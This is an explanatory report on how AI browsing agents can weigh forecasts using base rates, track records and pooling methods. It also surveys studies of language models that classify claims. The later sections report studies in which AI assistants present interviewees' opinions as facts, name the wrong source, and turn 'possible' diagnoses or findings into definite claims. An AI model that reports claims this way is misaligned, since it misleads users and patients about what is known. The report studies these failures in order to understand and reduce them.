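Forecasters often have a stake in being believed. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, because a stake in the result can also bias an honest opinion.

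Suppose an airline's chief executive publicly predicts completion for 98% of the mergers that go through and 90% of those that don't. The ratio of these rates is 1.09, so the prediction raises the estimate that a merger will go through from 15% to 16%. If the executive admits to doubts, which happens in 2% of successful mergers and 10% of failed ones, the estimate drops to about 3%. An agent should give much more weight to statements people make against their own interests.

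Often the agent can't tell who has a stake. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what to do if every expert may be biased, or if nobody knows which ones are, and suggests that people are in this situation much of the time. But an agent can at least check whether the analyst's bank is advising on the deal.

The executive may also know things that outsiders don't, such as what the regulator has told the board. People with a stake often have inside knowledge, so ignoring them all would discard some of the best-informed forecasts. A long track record already accounts for this, because the 60% and the 40% reflect whatever the analyst usually knows.

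The agent should treat a prediction differently when the analyst gives a reason for it. If the analyst says the deal is certain to be completed because the regulator has approved it, the agent can check whether the approval happened. It should then use the approval as evidence and mostly stop counting the analyst's confidence, which was based on that approval.

### Old forecasts

The article about the airlines appeared on 12 May. Suppose the regulator opens a full investigation in August, which happens to 10% of the mergers that go through by the end of the year and 40% of those that don't. The agent multiplies the odds by 0.25, and the estimate falls from 21% to about 6%. The analyst may well have changed their mind by then too, but the agent would still read "certain" in the May article.

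Time passing without news can be evidence. Suppose that successful deals of this kind close at an even rate through October, November and December. Two-thirds of them would then have closed by 1 December. If the airlines still haven't merged by that date, the odds fall to a third of what they were, which lowers the estimate from 21% to about 8%.

An old forecast is still worth about as much as on the day it appeared if nothing relevant has happened and the deadline is still far off. A new article repeating the forecast in July doesn't make it more recent. If the analyst looked at the deal again in July and still expects completion, that adds a little evidence, because they could have changed their mind.

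An agent needs to know when a forecaster made a prediction, but dates on web pages are unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) restricted a search to January to September 2024 and got a page dated 14 January that highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. They explain that sites update pages without changing the publication date, and that sidebars and comments add newer material to old pages. A May forecast could therefore appear beside an August headline and look as though the forecaster had taken the August news into account.

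### Forecasts that change the outcome

Predictions can affect whether a merger happens, though they can't affect an eclipse. Shareholders who read that a merger is certain may decide there is no point in voting against it. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it describes. If an analyst warns that the regulator will readily approve the deal, the pilots' union may start a campaign that stops it.

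If the 60% and the 40% come from the analyst's past predictions, they already include the analyst's usual influence on outcomes. They will be wrong for someone whose influence has suddenly grown. A browsing agent with millions of users could have this kind of influence itself if it told all of them that a bank was about to fail. For most questions, a prediction's effect on the outcome is probably small, and an agent has no good way to measure it.

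### Combining several probabilities

When several forecasters give probabilities, the simplest way for an agent to combine them is to average them, which researchers call *linear pooling*. This usually works better than picking one forecaster, because some of their errors cancel out. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) reports that the benefit depends on how expert the forecasters are and how independent their errors are. A group of weaker but independent forecasters can be more accurate than a group of better ones who all make the same mistakes.

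Averaging forecasts can lose information that the forecasters have. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees it. Their combined evidence makes it almost certain that the monster is under the third bed, but the average of their probabilities for that bed is only 49.98%.

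*Logarithmic pooling* handles confident predictions well. It averages the logarithms of the odds, which for two forecasters means multiplying their odds and taking the square root. If one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is about 25%, but according to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) the logarithmic pool is about 3%. The method gives very low probabilities more weight than ordinary averaging does, on the assumption that a person who says 0.1% has strong evidence.

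Pundits often state extreme probabilities carelessly, and one such forecast can move a logarithmic pool a long way. If four analysts say 60% and a fifth says 0.1%, the logarithmic pool is 26%, while the ordinary average is 48%. If an agent entered "certain" as 100%, the pool would be 100% unless another forecast was 0%. The agent has to use the analyst's record to translate "certain" into a realistic probability before pooling the forecasts.

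Both methods can also move an estimate too little. Suppose the base rate is 15% and two analysts each say 40%. Either kind of pooling gives 40%, which is correct if both analysts relied on the same information. But if each started from the base rate and then learned something different, each has evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.8, and combining the two pieces of evidence raises the estimate to 72%.

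Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, likewise argue that the choice between logarithmic pooling and multiplying the opinions together depends on whether the forecasters' information is shared or private. They think averaging can be justified as a procedure but not as a way to find the truth. That seems too harsh as practical advice for a browsing agent, which often can't tell whether forecasters relied on the same information. An ordinary average also keeps one careless extreme forecast from ruining the estimate.

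A *prediction market* pools forecasts by letting people buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the merger goes through. A price of 25 cents suggests a probability of about 25%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can make money by correcting it, and people who are sure of their information can bet more. The price can mislead if there are few traders, or if they don't want to tie up money until December. The contract may also define completion differently from the user.

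An agent can easily count the same evidence twice when it uses a market price. If the price is 25 cents and the traders have already read the analyst's forecast, multiplying the odds by 1.5 again would wrongly raise the estimate to 33%. The agent's own estimate may not be independent of the market either. Paleka and colleagues point out that a language model can copy market probabilities from its training data or search results. An agent that averages its own estimate with the market's could therefore be counting the market's estimate twice.

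### Report, weigh or leave out

After reading the forecasts, an agent has to decide what to tell the user. There is a reasonable case for each of three policies.

One option is to report who predicts what without adding a judgement. Users can check such an answer against the sources, and it stays accurate even if the merger fails. They can also apply their own knowledge of the speakers, and a mistaken estimate by one popular agent can't spread to everyone who uses it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives this option some support, with reasons to doubt that novices can reliably choose between experts, whether by studying the issue or by judging the experts' reliability. But that argument applies to users too, and it is weaker for AI agents now that AI systems match the best human forecasters on standard tournament questions.

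This policy works for questions like "What do analysts expect?" It fails when someone needs an estimate to make a decision, such as whether to accept a job at the smaller airline. The user then gets a list of confident predictions with no base rate, and has to do the hardest part, forming an estimate, alone. The answer is also less neutral than it looks, because the agent has already chosen which forecasts to include. If it lists five articles that repeat one analyst, it misleads the user even though every attribution is correct.

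Another policy is for the agent to weigh the forecasts by the forecasters' track records and evidence, then give a probability. This answers the question "What will happen?", and people can later score the agent's accuracy, which they can't do if it only quotes others. The agent also finds base rates and spots copied forecasts, which it can do faster than most users.

Its weakness is that the agent may have to guess the inputs. If the base rate could be 10% to 30% and the likelihood ratio 1 to 3, the answer could be anywhere from 10% to 56%. Reporting only "21%" would hide this uncertainty, so the agent should give a range and say which base rate it used. Models may also handle the evidence badly. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave science questions to GPT-4o, an older model. Its average stated confidence was 92.5% without any evidence and 98.6% with good evidence.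 When they added sentences contradicting the good evidence, its average confidence was still 97.7%.

The remaining policy is to leave forecasts out of factual answers. The user then gets only statements that someone could check now, with no forecasts that could be mistaken for facts or go out of date. Fact-checkers work in much the same way. The policy suits questions like "Has the merger gone through?" and requests for a timeline of events so far.

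A policy of reporting only current facts fails when those facts matter mainly for what they imply about the future. Someone who asks about the weather at sea before a sailing trip needs tomorrow's forecast, and an answer limited to current conditions could be dangerous. Forecasts can also be news themselves, as when a central bank cuts its growth forecast. And a strict version of the policy would leave out a predicted eclipse, which is more certain than many reported facts.

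Many questions don't fit neatly under one policy. If a user asks in June what is going on with the two airlines, a good answer could use parts of all three:

> The airlines have not merged. Their shareholders vote on 30 September. One analyst says completion this year is certain, but only about 15% of mergers at this stage go through by the end of the year. My rough estimate is a 20% chance that they merge this year.

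A user who only wanted to know whether the merger had happened can stop after the first sentence.

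## Can language models tell facts, opinions and forecasts apart?

An agent has to recognise that a sentence is a forecast before it can look up a base rate or a track record. Researchers usually test this kind of skill as a *classification* task. They give a model one sentence and a list of labels, then compare its choice with the label that human annotators chose. When asked, models in 2026 recognise most statements about the future, but they miss many vague ones. Several of the standard lists also include no label for forecasts.

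### Five tasks and their labels

Several established tasks look as if they should separate the sentences about the airline merger. Applied to two of those sentences, their rules imply these labels:

| Task | What it asks | "The boards met on 3 May" | "The airlines will be one company by Christmas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event factuality | Does the text present the event as having happened? | True | Unknown |
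| Hedge detection | Does any word weaken the claim? | No hedge | No hedge |
| Subjectivity detection | Is this the writer's personal opinion? | Objective | Objective |
| Check-worthiness | Would the public want to know if it is true? | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Forward-looking statements | Is it about the company's future, and how specific is it? | Not forward-looking | Specific and forward-looking |

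Only two of the five tasks tell the sentences apart.

In *event factuality*, annotators mark how firmly the writer, or someone the writer quotes, commits to an event. The labels are true, false, probably true, probably false and unknown. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) gave language models a version of this task in which future events count as unknown unless the text indicates a probability. The unknown label also covers events that aren't forecasts. In "An analyst said the boards met on 3 May", the meeting is unknown from the writer's point of view, because the writer vouches only for what the analyst said.

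*Hedge detection* looks for words such as "may" and "reportedly", none of which appear in the five merger sentences. The task therefore picks out cautious forecasts but misses confident ones, which an agent most needs to notice.

*Check-worthiness* mixes up whether people care about a claim with whether anyone can check it. ClaimBuster, an early system, defined a claim as a sentence whose truth or falsity would interest the general public. Many people would like to know whether two airlines will merge, for example, but nobody can check that yet. *Towards Automated Factchecking* dropped importance from the definition for a similar reason. It uses seven labels, including "prediction", which applied to 4.4% of the sentences it analysed from British political television.

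Even that scheme has trouble with quoted predictions, because each sentence gets only one label. Its example of a prediction is a research institute saying that school funding will have fallen by 5%. A very similar sentence, in which the Brexit secretary says he would guarantee free movement for bankers, appears as an example of a quote.

The *forward-looking statement* task comes from finance and fits forecasts best. It sorts sentences from company reports into specific statements about the future, nonspecific ones, and sentences that aren't about the future. It still puts a scheduled shareholders' vote in the same category as a guess about a Christmas merger.

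### Why "fact or opinion" has no place for a forecast

The best-known test of how well people tell factual statements from opinions is a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It asked 5,035 Americans to sort ten statements, five of each kind. *Measuring vagueness and subjectivity in texts* (Icard, Claveau and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 26% classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% all five opinions.

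Those figures understate how well people did, because they count one mistake in five statements as a failure. For each of the ten statements, a majority chose the right label, ranging from 54% to 77% for the factual statements and from 68% to 80% for the opinions.

None of the ten statements in Pew's test was a forecast, so the test gives no human baseline for recognising one. Forecasts don't fit Pew's definitions either. Pew defined a factual statement as one that objective evidence could prove or disprove, and an opinion as one that rested on the speaker's values and beliefs and that evidence couldn't definitively settle. In May, the prediction that the airlines will be one company by Christmas isn't factual, because nobody can prove or disprove it yet. It isn't an opinion either, because it isn't a matter of values and anyone will be able to look up the answer by 26 December.

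The Pew statement closest to a forecast was that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy", which implies a prediction about what will happen without one. Pew classified it as an opinion, and so did most respondents.

Icard and colleagues ran the same ten statements through VAGO, a rule-based tool with a list of 1,640 vague words. VAGO treats a sentence as opinion if it contains a word from the list's subjective categories. It labelled eight of the ten statements as opinions. Pew had classed three of those as factual, and they were VAGO's only mistakes. The words "highest" and "largest" triggered the opinion label in two sentences about American spending, and "significant" triggered it in one about territory that ISIS had lost.

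VAGO would probably lean the other way on confident forecasts, classifying them as facts. "The airlines will be one company by Christmas" contains no vague adjective, so it counts as a fact under VAGO's rule. The tool's French list counts *probablement* ("probably") as a sign of subjectivity. If the English list does the same, adding "probably" would change the label from fact to opinion. An agent that trusted facts more than opinions would then give more weight to the less careful author's forecast.

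Newer systems learn from labelled examples instead of word lists, but the labels have the same gap. In CheckThat!, a competition for fact-checking software, entrants sort newspaper sentences into subjective and objective. According to *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), the competition's guidelines count "reported third-party opinions" as objective. In *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, Heil and Bang (2025) give a forecast from the data, "The trend is expected to reverse as soon as next month," as an example of an objective sentence. They explain that objective sentences present facts or predictions without personal bias.

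Under these rules, four of the five merger sentences are objective. The meeting and the vote are facts, the analyst's forecast is a reported third-party opinion, and the writer's own forecast expresses no emotion. Only the sentence containing "behaved arrogantly" is subjective. An agent that used the labels to keep opinions out of its answer would still include both forecasts.

The labels "objective" and "subjective" mostly depend on a sentence's tone. To get more training data, Heil and Bang had GPT-4o rewrite objective sentences in subjective styles. One of the original sentences forecast a change in a trend as soon as next month. A rewrite that begins "A glorious transformation awaits us" makes the same forecast with more certainty, but it is labeled "subjective".

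Scores on this task are also modest. Researchers usually report *F1*, which has a maximum of 1 and combines *precision*, the share of a model's picks that are right, with *recall*, the share of sentences with a given label that it identifies. Heil and Bang's entry scored 0.68, averaged over the two labels, and came 16th of 24. Another model they tried found no subjective sentences in the test data but still scored 0.84 on the objective ones, because most of the sentences were objective.

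Subjectivity detectors are already available as browser tools. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one that highlights subjective sentences and shows a gauge from "objective" to "highly subjective". Its classifier, trained on data from the 2023 CheckThat! competition, scored 0.78 in English. If that data was labelled under the same guidelines, the tool could rate an article full of flatly worded predictions as "objective".

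### Three labels for hurricane forecasts

Adding a third label to "fact" and "opinion" doesn't help identify forecasts if that label also measures style. The US National Hurricane Center publishes discussions in which its forecasters explain their predictions. Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) labelled these discussions opinionated, balanced or factual in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity*, but all three kinds contain forecasts.

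"Opinionated" meant that the forecaster used the first person ("I think", "I prefer"), "balanced" meant sustained reasoning without the first person, and "factual" meant a short discussion with little reasoning. A search for "I", "my" and "me" matched the "opinionated" label on all 250 discussions in a test set, and found 813 opinionated discussions among 12,704.

The examples show that this has little to do with claim type. In the opinionated example, a forecaster prefers to keep the estimate of a storm's current strength at 35 knots. The factual example is the final bulletin on a dying storm, and it includes a forecast that the storm probably won't regenerate.

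Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, separately applied the scheme to 40 discussions and gave the same label to 34. Opus matched Sonnet on all 27 discussions that Sonnet labelled opinionated or balanced, but labelled six of Sonnet's 13 factual discussions balanced. Azizi and colleagues attribute these disagreements to the boundary between factual and balanced, since the amount of reasoning in a text varies continuously. No human checked the labels, and two models from the same family may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right.

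The labels were a side project. The main finding was that adding the discussions to weather data cut the average error of 24-hour wind forecasts from 9.89 to 8.90 knots. The prediction models were given the text of the discussions but not the labels.

### Recognising sentences about the future

Models do better when the labels ask directly about the future.

| Test | General model, not trained for the task | Model trained for the task |
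|---|---|---|
| Company reports, 2023 | ChatGPT 65%, GPT-4 57% | FinBERT 88% |
| Wikipedia sentences, 2025 | Llama 3 76% | Llama 3 93% |
| Company reports, November 2026 | Jev 80%, GPT-6 Luna 78% | FinBERT 92% |

The 2023 scores come from *Is ChatGPT a Financial Expert?* (Guo, Xu and Yang, 2023) and are now out of date. The paper defined forward-looking statements as "beliefs and opinions" about a firm's future, which shows how easily forecasts are classed as opinions.

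The most recent results are from Liu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Decision Models for Financial NLP*. TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both returned a probability for each label instead of writing an answer. FinBERT, a much smaller language model built for finance and then trained on this task, did better than both. Some of that lead may come from learning the annotators' habits, which the other two had to guess from a short description.

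The models had the most trouble with vague forecasts. Jev found 65% of the non-specific forward-looking statements and GPT-6 Luna found 53%, compared with 91% for FinBERT. A sentence such as "Our fleet leaves us well placed for growth" sounds like it describes the company today, so a model can easily miss the prediction. Larger models that reason before answering might catch more, but Liu and colleagues didn't test any on this task.

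For the Wikipedia test in *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions*, Prashar, Shukla and Jatowt (2025) collected 19,540 sentences about well-known people, places and organisations. They tried to remove the easy clues by hiding dates, modal verbs that signal intent, and phrases like "plans to". Llama 3, an older open model from Meta, still got 76% right without training on the task and 78% after seeing five examples. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since the data was split almost evenly.

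The 93% after training is less impressive than it looks. Another language model produced most of the labels, and the dataset kept only sentences that model labelled with high confidence, about 27,000 of the 149,000 or so collected. When two people labelled 2,000 of the sentences, their agreement with the model gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two labels were equally common, that would mean agreeing on roughly 88% of sentences. A model that matches the labels 93% of the time has therefore probably learned some of the labelling model's mistakes.

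Hiding the clues makes sense because grammar doesn't reliably show whether a claim is a fact, an opinion or a forecast. "Shareholders vote on 30 September" is in the present tense but describes the future. "The merger is a done deal" is also in the present tense, but if it is written in May, before the vote, it is a forecast, and arguably a very bold one. "The chief executive will often skip board meetings" contains "will" but describes a habit more than it predicts anything. The headline "Regulator to wave merger through" is a forecast with no tensed verb.

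### Whose forecast is it?

An agent also has to attribute each forecast to the right source. Murzaku and Rambow tested this on FactBank, a collection of news sentences with event-factuality labels. In their example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the writer commits only to Trurit having said this, while Trurit commits to the phasing out. Similarly, the writer of the merger article vouches only for the analyst having made the statement, not for the merger.

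Models were far better at identifying the writer's view than a quoted speaker's. The best F1 score for the writer's view was 0.79, from OpenAI's o1, compared with 0.25 for quoted speakers, from DeepSeek R1.

The second score exaggerates the problem. To get credit, a model had to find the exact word for the event, name the speaker in FactBank's format (for Trurit, "Inc.") and choose the right label. Without an extra step that translated names into that format, R1 scored 0.18. FactBank also has an odd rule about the future, under which the event in "Mary said it will happen" counts as unknown even from Mary's point of view. R1 often answered "true" or "probably true" in such cases, which seems a fair description of what Mary thinks.

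The most common kind of error, with 123 cases, was naming the wrong speaker. The models often named the writer instead of the person quoted, which would present an analyst's forecast as the article's own claim. All the models in this test date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do much better.

Some newer datasets record more of what an agent needs. *ClaimPT* (2026), a collection of Portuguese news articles, labels each claim with who made it and when. It also links pronouns such as "he" to the full name earlier in the article. Researchers could use labels like these to test whether a model correctly dates a forecast made in May but reported in an August article.

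### Belief, knowledge and fact

Reporting a forecast faithfully means saying what someone believes without first deciding whether they are right. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this called KaBLE, which has 13 tasks and uses 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false. In the task that got the most attention, the model is given "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and the right answer is always yes, though the model can also answer no or undeterminable.

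The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), tested 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the user's belief was true to 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the user instead of answering the question.

*Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the newer models tested handled 95% of false beliefs correctly when the beliefs belonged to a third person, as in "Mary believes that X", compared with 62.6% when they belonged to the user. Browsing agents mostly read about other people's beliefs, and a sentence like "An analyst believes the merger will go through" is much closer to the one about Mary. The limitation is therefore less worrying for browsing agents than the title suggests.

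A retest in August 2026 found that accuracy depends heavily on how the belief is worded. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave the first-person task to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 18 different expressions of belief. Accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones with "I believe", and 50 points lower with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

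Nguyen and Salim also varied the stated confidence. The five largest models did well when the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident, but at "100% confident" their accuracy on false statements dropped by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model. They apparently responded to total certainty by checking the claim instead of noting who held it. Pundits often express total certainty, though the experiment used checkable statements made by a user, not forecasts made by a third person.

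The models' written reasoning suggests what went wrong. In a sample of it, about 43% of the responses mainly checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, those responses were right 25% of the time and the rest were right 76% of the time. This alone doesn't prove that fact-checking caused the errors, because some prompts may have encouraged both. So Nguyen and Salim changed the instructions:

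| Instruction about fact-checking | Accuracy on false statements |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Required | 37% |
| Allowed | 57% |
| Forbidden | 81% |

These are averages for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Adding one instruction removed most of the errors, so the models could do the task but had been answering a different question. A browsing agent would make the same mistake if a user asked what analysts expect and it replied that the analysts are wrong.

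Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models, but *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports their scores on a different belief test. It tests the same beliefs in several ways and gives credit only if every answer is right. In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, scored 12.3. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

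Verbs can also mislead people. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models, found that both people and models are more inclined to assume John is mistaken after reading "John thinks" than when his belief is only implied by where he looks for something. An agent that writes "the analyst thinks the merger will go through" may therefore imply doubt it has no evidence for, so "the analyst said" would be safer.

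### What a good classification score shows

A model that labels test sentences well may still do badly on real pages, partly because predictions are rarer there than in most test sets. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of predictions and wrongly flags 10% of other sentences. On an evenly split test set, it would be right 90% of the time. But 1,000 sentences from the British television programmes would contain about 44 predictions. The classifier would flag 40 of them along with 96 other sentences, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong. Its flags would be more reliable on articles about a pending merger, which contain more predictions.

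Test sets also tend to leave out sentences that people can't agree on. Full Fact's volunteers labelled 6,304 sentences, but the published breakdown covers only the 4,080 on which a majority chose the same label. A browsing agent has to handle disputed sentences too. Some may have no right label, and an agent would do better to quote those than to force them into a category.

Recognising a forecast is also a separate skill from judging one. Liu and colleagues gave Jev and GPT-6 Luna social media posts about companies and asked whether each company's share price would rise or fall the next day. The models had labelled about 80% of the forward-looking statements correctly, but they did hardly better than chance on this task. It was a very hard test, since they saw no past prices and short-term price movements are close to random. The result shows that a high score for spotting predictions is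 weak evidence of how well a model can weigh them, but it doesn't contradict the strong results of AI systems in forecasting tournaments.

The biggest gap is between labelling a sentence and writing about it. A classification question reminds the model to think about claim type, but a user's question about what is going on with the two airlines does not. Nguyen and Salim's results show how much a reminder can matter. In Jiao and colleagues' test of badly sourced claims, GPT-4o's correct judgements were usually lost when it passed on only a summary.

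A better test would use the same article twice. The model would first answer an ordinary question about the merger, then, in a separate conversation, label each sentence it had relied on as fact, opinion or forecast. Researchers could count the forecasts that it labelled correctly but had stated as facts in its answer. If there were many, training it to classify sentences better would help little, because it could already identify the forecasts.

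## Do AI answers restate opinions and predictions as facts?

AI answers sometimes restate opinions as facts. In the largest test so far, journalists found that about one answer in 16 seriously failed to separate the two. In other experiments, models dropped words like "possible" and "may" far more often. Nobody seems to have published a count for predictions, so the best available evidence is about these closely related errors.

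### The broadcasters' test

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest test. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and checked whether the assistant had added its own opinions and whether the answer clearly distinguished opinion from fact.

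The journalists found significant problems with separating opinion from fact in 6% of answers, compared with 31% for sourcing and 20% for accuracy. The four assistants had similar rates, from 6% to 8%.

The 6% probably understates how often an assistant goes wrong when it has an opinion to report, because some of the questions, such as where Elon Musk comes from, hardly involve opinions. "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" does involve them, and 40% of the answers to it had a significant problem, compared with 14% for the Musk question. Both figures cover every kind of problem except sourcing, so they are only weak evidence of how the 6% divides between questions.

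The rate also ranged from 1% to 17% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, so this is the difference between one bad answer and about 20. Some of the gap may come from the journalists who rated the answers, because the EBU warns that they may have applied the same instructions differently. The assistants may also be weaker in some languages.

The BBC had run a smaller version of the test six months earlier, which allows a rough comparison. Problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% of 362 answers to 3% of 237. That drop is too large to be luck, but the test changed as well as the models. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which should have made the earlier answers better. The second round's organisers had to choose questions further in advance, so fewer questions concerned fast-moving news, which probably made the later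 answers better.

The broadcasters don't seem to have repeated the test in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a news report from July, still relies on the October 2025 figures. During the test, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, so the 6% figure may be well out of date.

### Whose claim was it?

When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot answered that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. Czech Radio's evaluator complained that Copilot had presented an interviewee's words as facts.

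Opinions from interviews may be especially easy to restate as facts. An interview may name the speaker only at the top, then present paragraphs of that person's claims as plain statements. If an assistant takes one paragraph from the middle, it gets a confident statement with no name attached. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether this happened with Copilot.

Copilot also wrote that NATO membership "is considered an effective defense", without saying who considers it one. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* describes the same problem. The study tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads) with questions on collections of up to 300 documents about TikTok. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained unsupported statements. Even when the models hedged with a phrase like "is seen as", they didn't say who saw it that way. The sample was small, one person rated all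 the answers, and the 12 answers include errors other than missing attribution.

Radio-Canada asked Copilot how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, and Copilot replied that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those its trading partners applied. This was the White House's account, which several economists had refuted. It isn't really an opinion, since anyone with the figures can check the calculation, but the journalists counted it anyway. The 6% therefore seems to include claims other than opinions that an assistant should have attributed to someone, which makes it more relevant to forecasts than the word "opinion" suggests.

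Other answers named the wrong speaker. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, when SVT had only reported what critics said. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the Los Angeles fires, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Such mistakes can mislead a user nearly as much as leaving the name out, because a broadcaster's reporting sounds more like established fact than one researcher's view does.

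The test may have encouraged some of these mistakes. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which most users don't ask for. The EBU suspects that Gemini sometimes responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to its work.

### From "possible" to definite

Hedges are easier to study than opinions because the original wording shows how sure the writer was. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, built a benchmark from 1,200 clinical documents, such as discharge summaries and radiology reports. A program found 9,184 phrases in them that pair a condition with a degree of certainty, such as "possible pneumonia", and sorted the phrases into five levels. One level was for conditions the doctor had ruled out, and the other four ranged from "likely" to conditions the doctor only planned to check for.

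Three models from 2025 then summarised the document for the patient's next clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. Each model did both tasks with a plain prompt and again with a warning prompt, which told it to add no new diagnoses and to keep uncertain statements uncertain.

With the plain prompt, the models mentioned only 33% to 55% of the conditions. For the ones they did mention, Du and colleagues checked whether the degree of certainty was still the same:

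| Model and task | Same certainty, plain prompt | Same certainty, warning | Became definite, plain prompt | Became definite, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 34% | 43% | 45% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 39% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |
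| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 38% | 48% | 43% | 34% |

With a plain prompt, the models turned roughly two in five of the conditions that remained into definite statements. They made a statement less certain only 1% to 2% of the time. The warning raised the share with the right certainty by 7 to 19 percentage points, to 63% at best.

The two-in-five figure covers all the phrases in the benchmark, including about 35% that were already definite because they said that the patient did not have the condition. The share of truly uncertain diagnoses that became definite would be around 60% if those phrases rarely counted as errors, and lower if many of them did. The program that found the phrases also made mistakes, and two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample to be correct.

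Du and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the certainty of 500 phrases. It got 78% right, although it had preserved the certainty of no more than 46% when writing with a plain prompt. The two samples were different, but the large gap suggests that the model often detected the uncertainty and left it out anyway, as GPT-4o did with bad sourcing in Jiao and colleagues' test.

### Rewriting science

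Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested somewhat newer models on single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Some tasks were simple paraphrases, while in others the model rewrote a finding for *The New York Times* or explained a scan to a patient. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. The 129 people who judged a sample of the same pairs often disagreed with each other, but GPT-5.4 mini's judgments were closer to their average than a typical person's were.

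The level of certainty changed in 38% to 75% of the scientific rewrites and 13% to 38% of the medical ones. Most of the models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The results for the largest models in the newspaper task were more mixed:

| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |

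GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain, so not every model tends to exaggerate. An agent built on GPT-5.4 might instead misreport an analyst's "certain" as "likely".

Tests on single sentences may exaggerate the problem. When Belem and colleagues gave five models whole abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims. They increased it at least three times as often as they decreased it, though people haven't yet checked this version of the measure as thoroughly as the single-sentence one.

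An earlier study, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), tested for a related error, in which summaries make broader claims than the original papers. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is one such broad claim, because it leaves out which patients took the drug and how many benefited. Even when asked to be accurate, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

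The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", and the paper's own abstract used nearly the same words. But that phrase suggests a ratio of rates, which would be smaller than the ratio of odds. If 20% of the human summaries had overgeneralised, the models' rate would be about 55%, less than three times as high.

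Live Science also reports that asking for accuracy made the chatbots about twice as likely to overgeneralise as asking for a simple summary. This seems to conflict with the clinical results, where a warning helped, but the difference may be that the clinical prompt said exactly what to preserve. Belem and colleagues found something similar when they added instructions one at a time. Telling models to keep the meaning, and then to add nothing unsupported, reduced errors in both directions but didn't remove the bias towards certainty. An explicit instruction to preserve certainty removed most of that bias, though about 40% of the rewrites still differed from the original in certainty, with increases and decreases roughly balanced.

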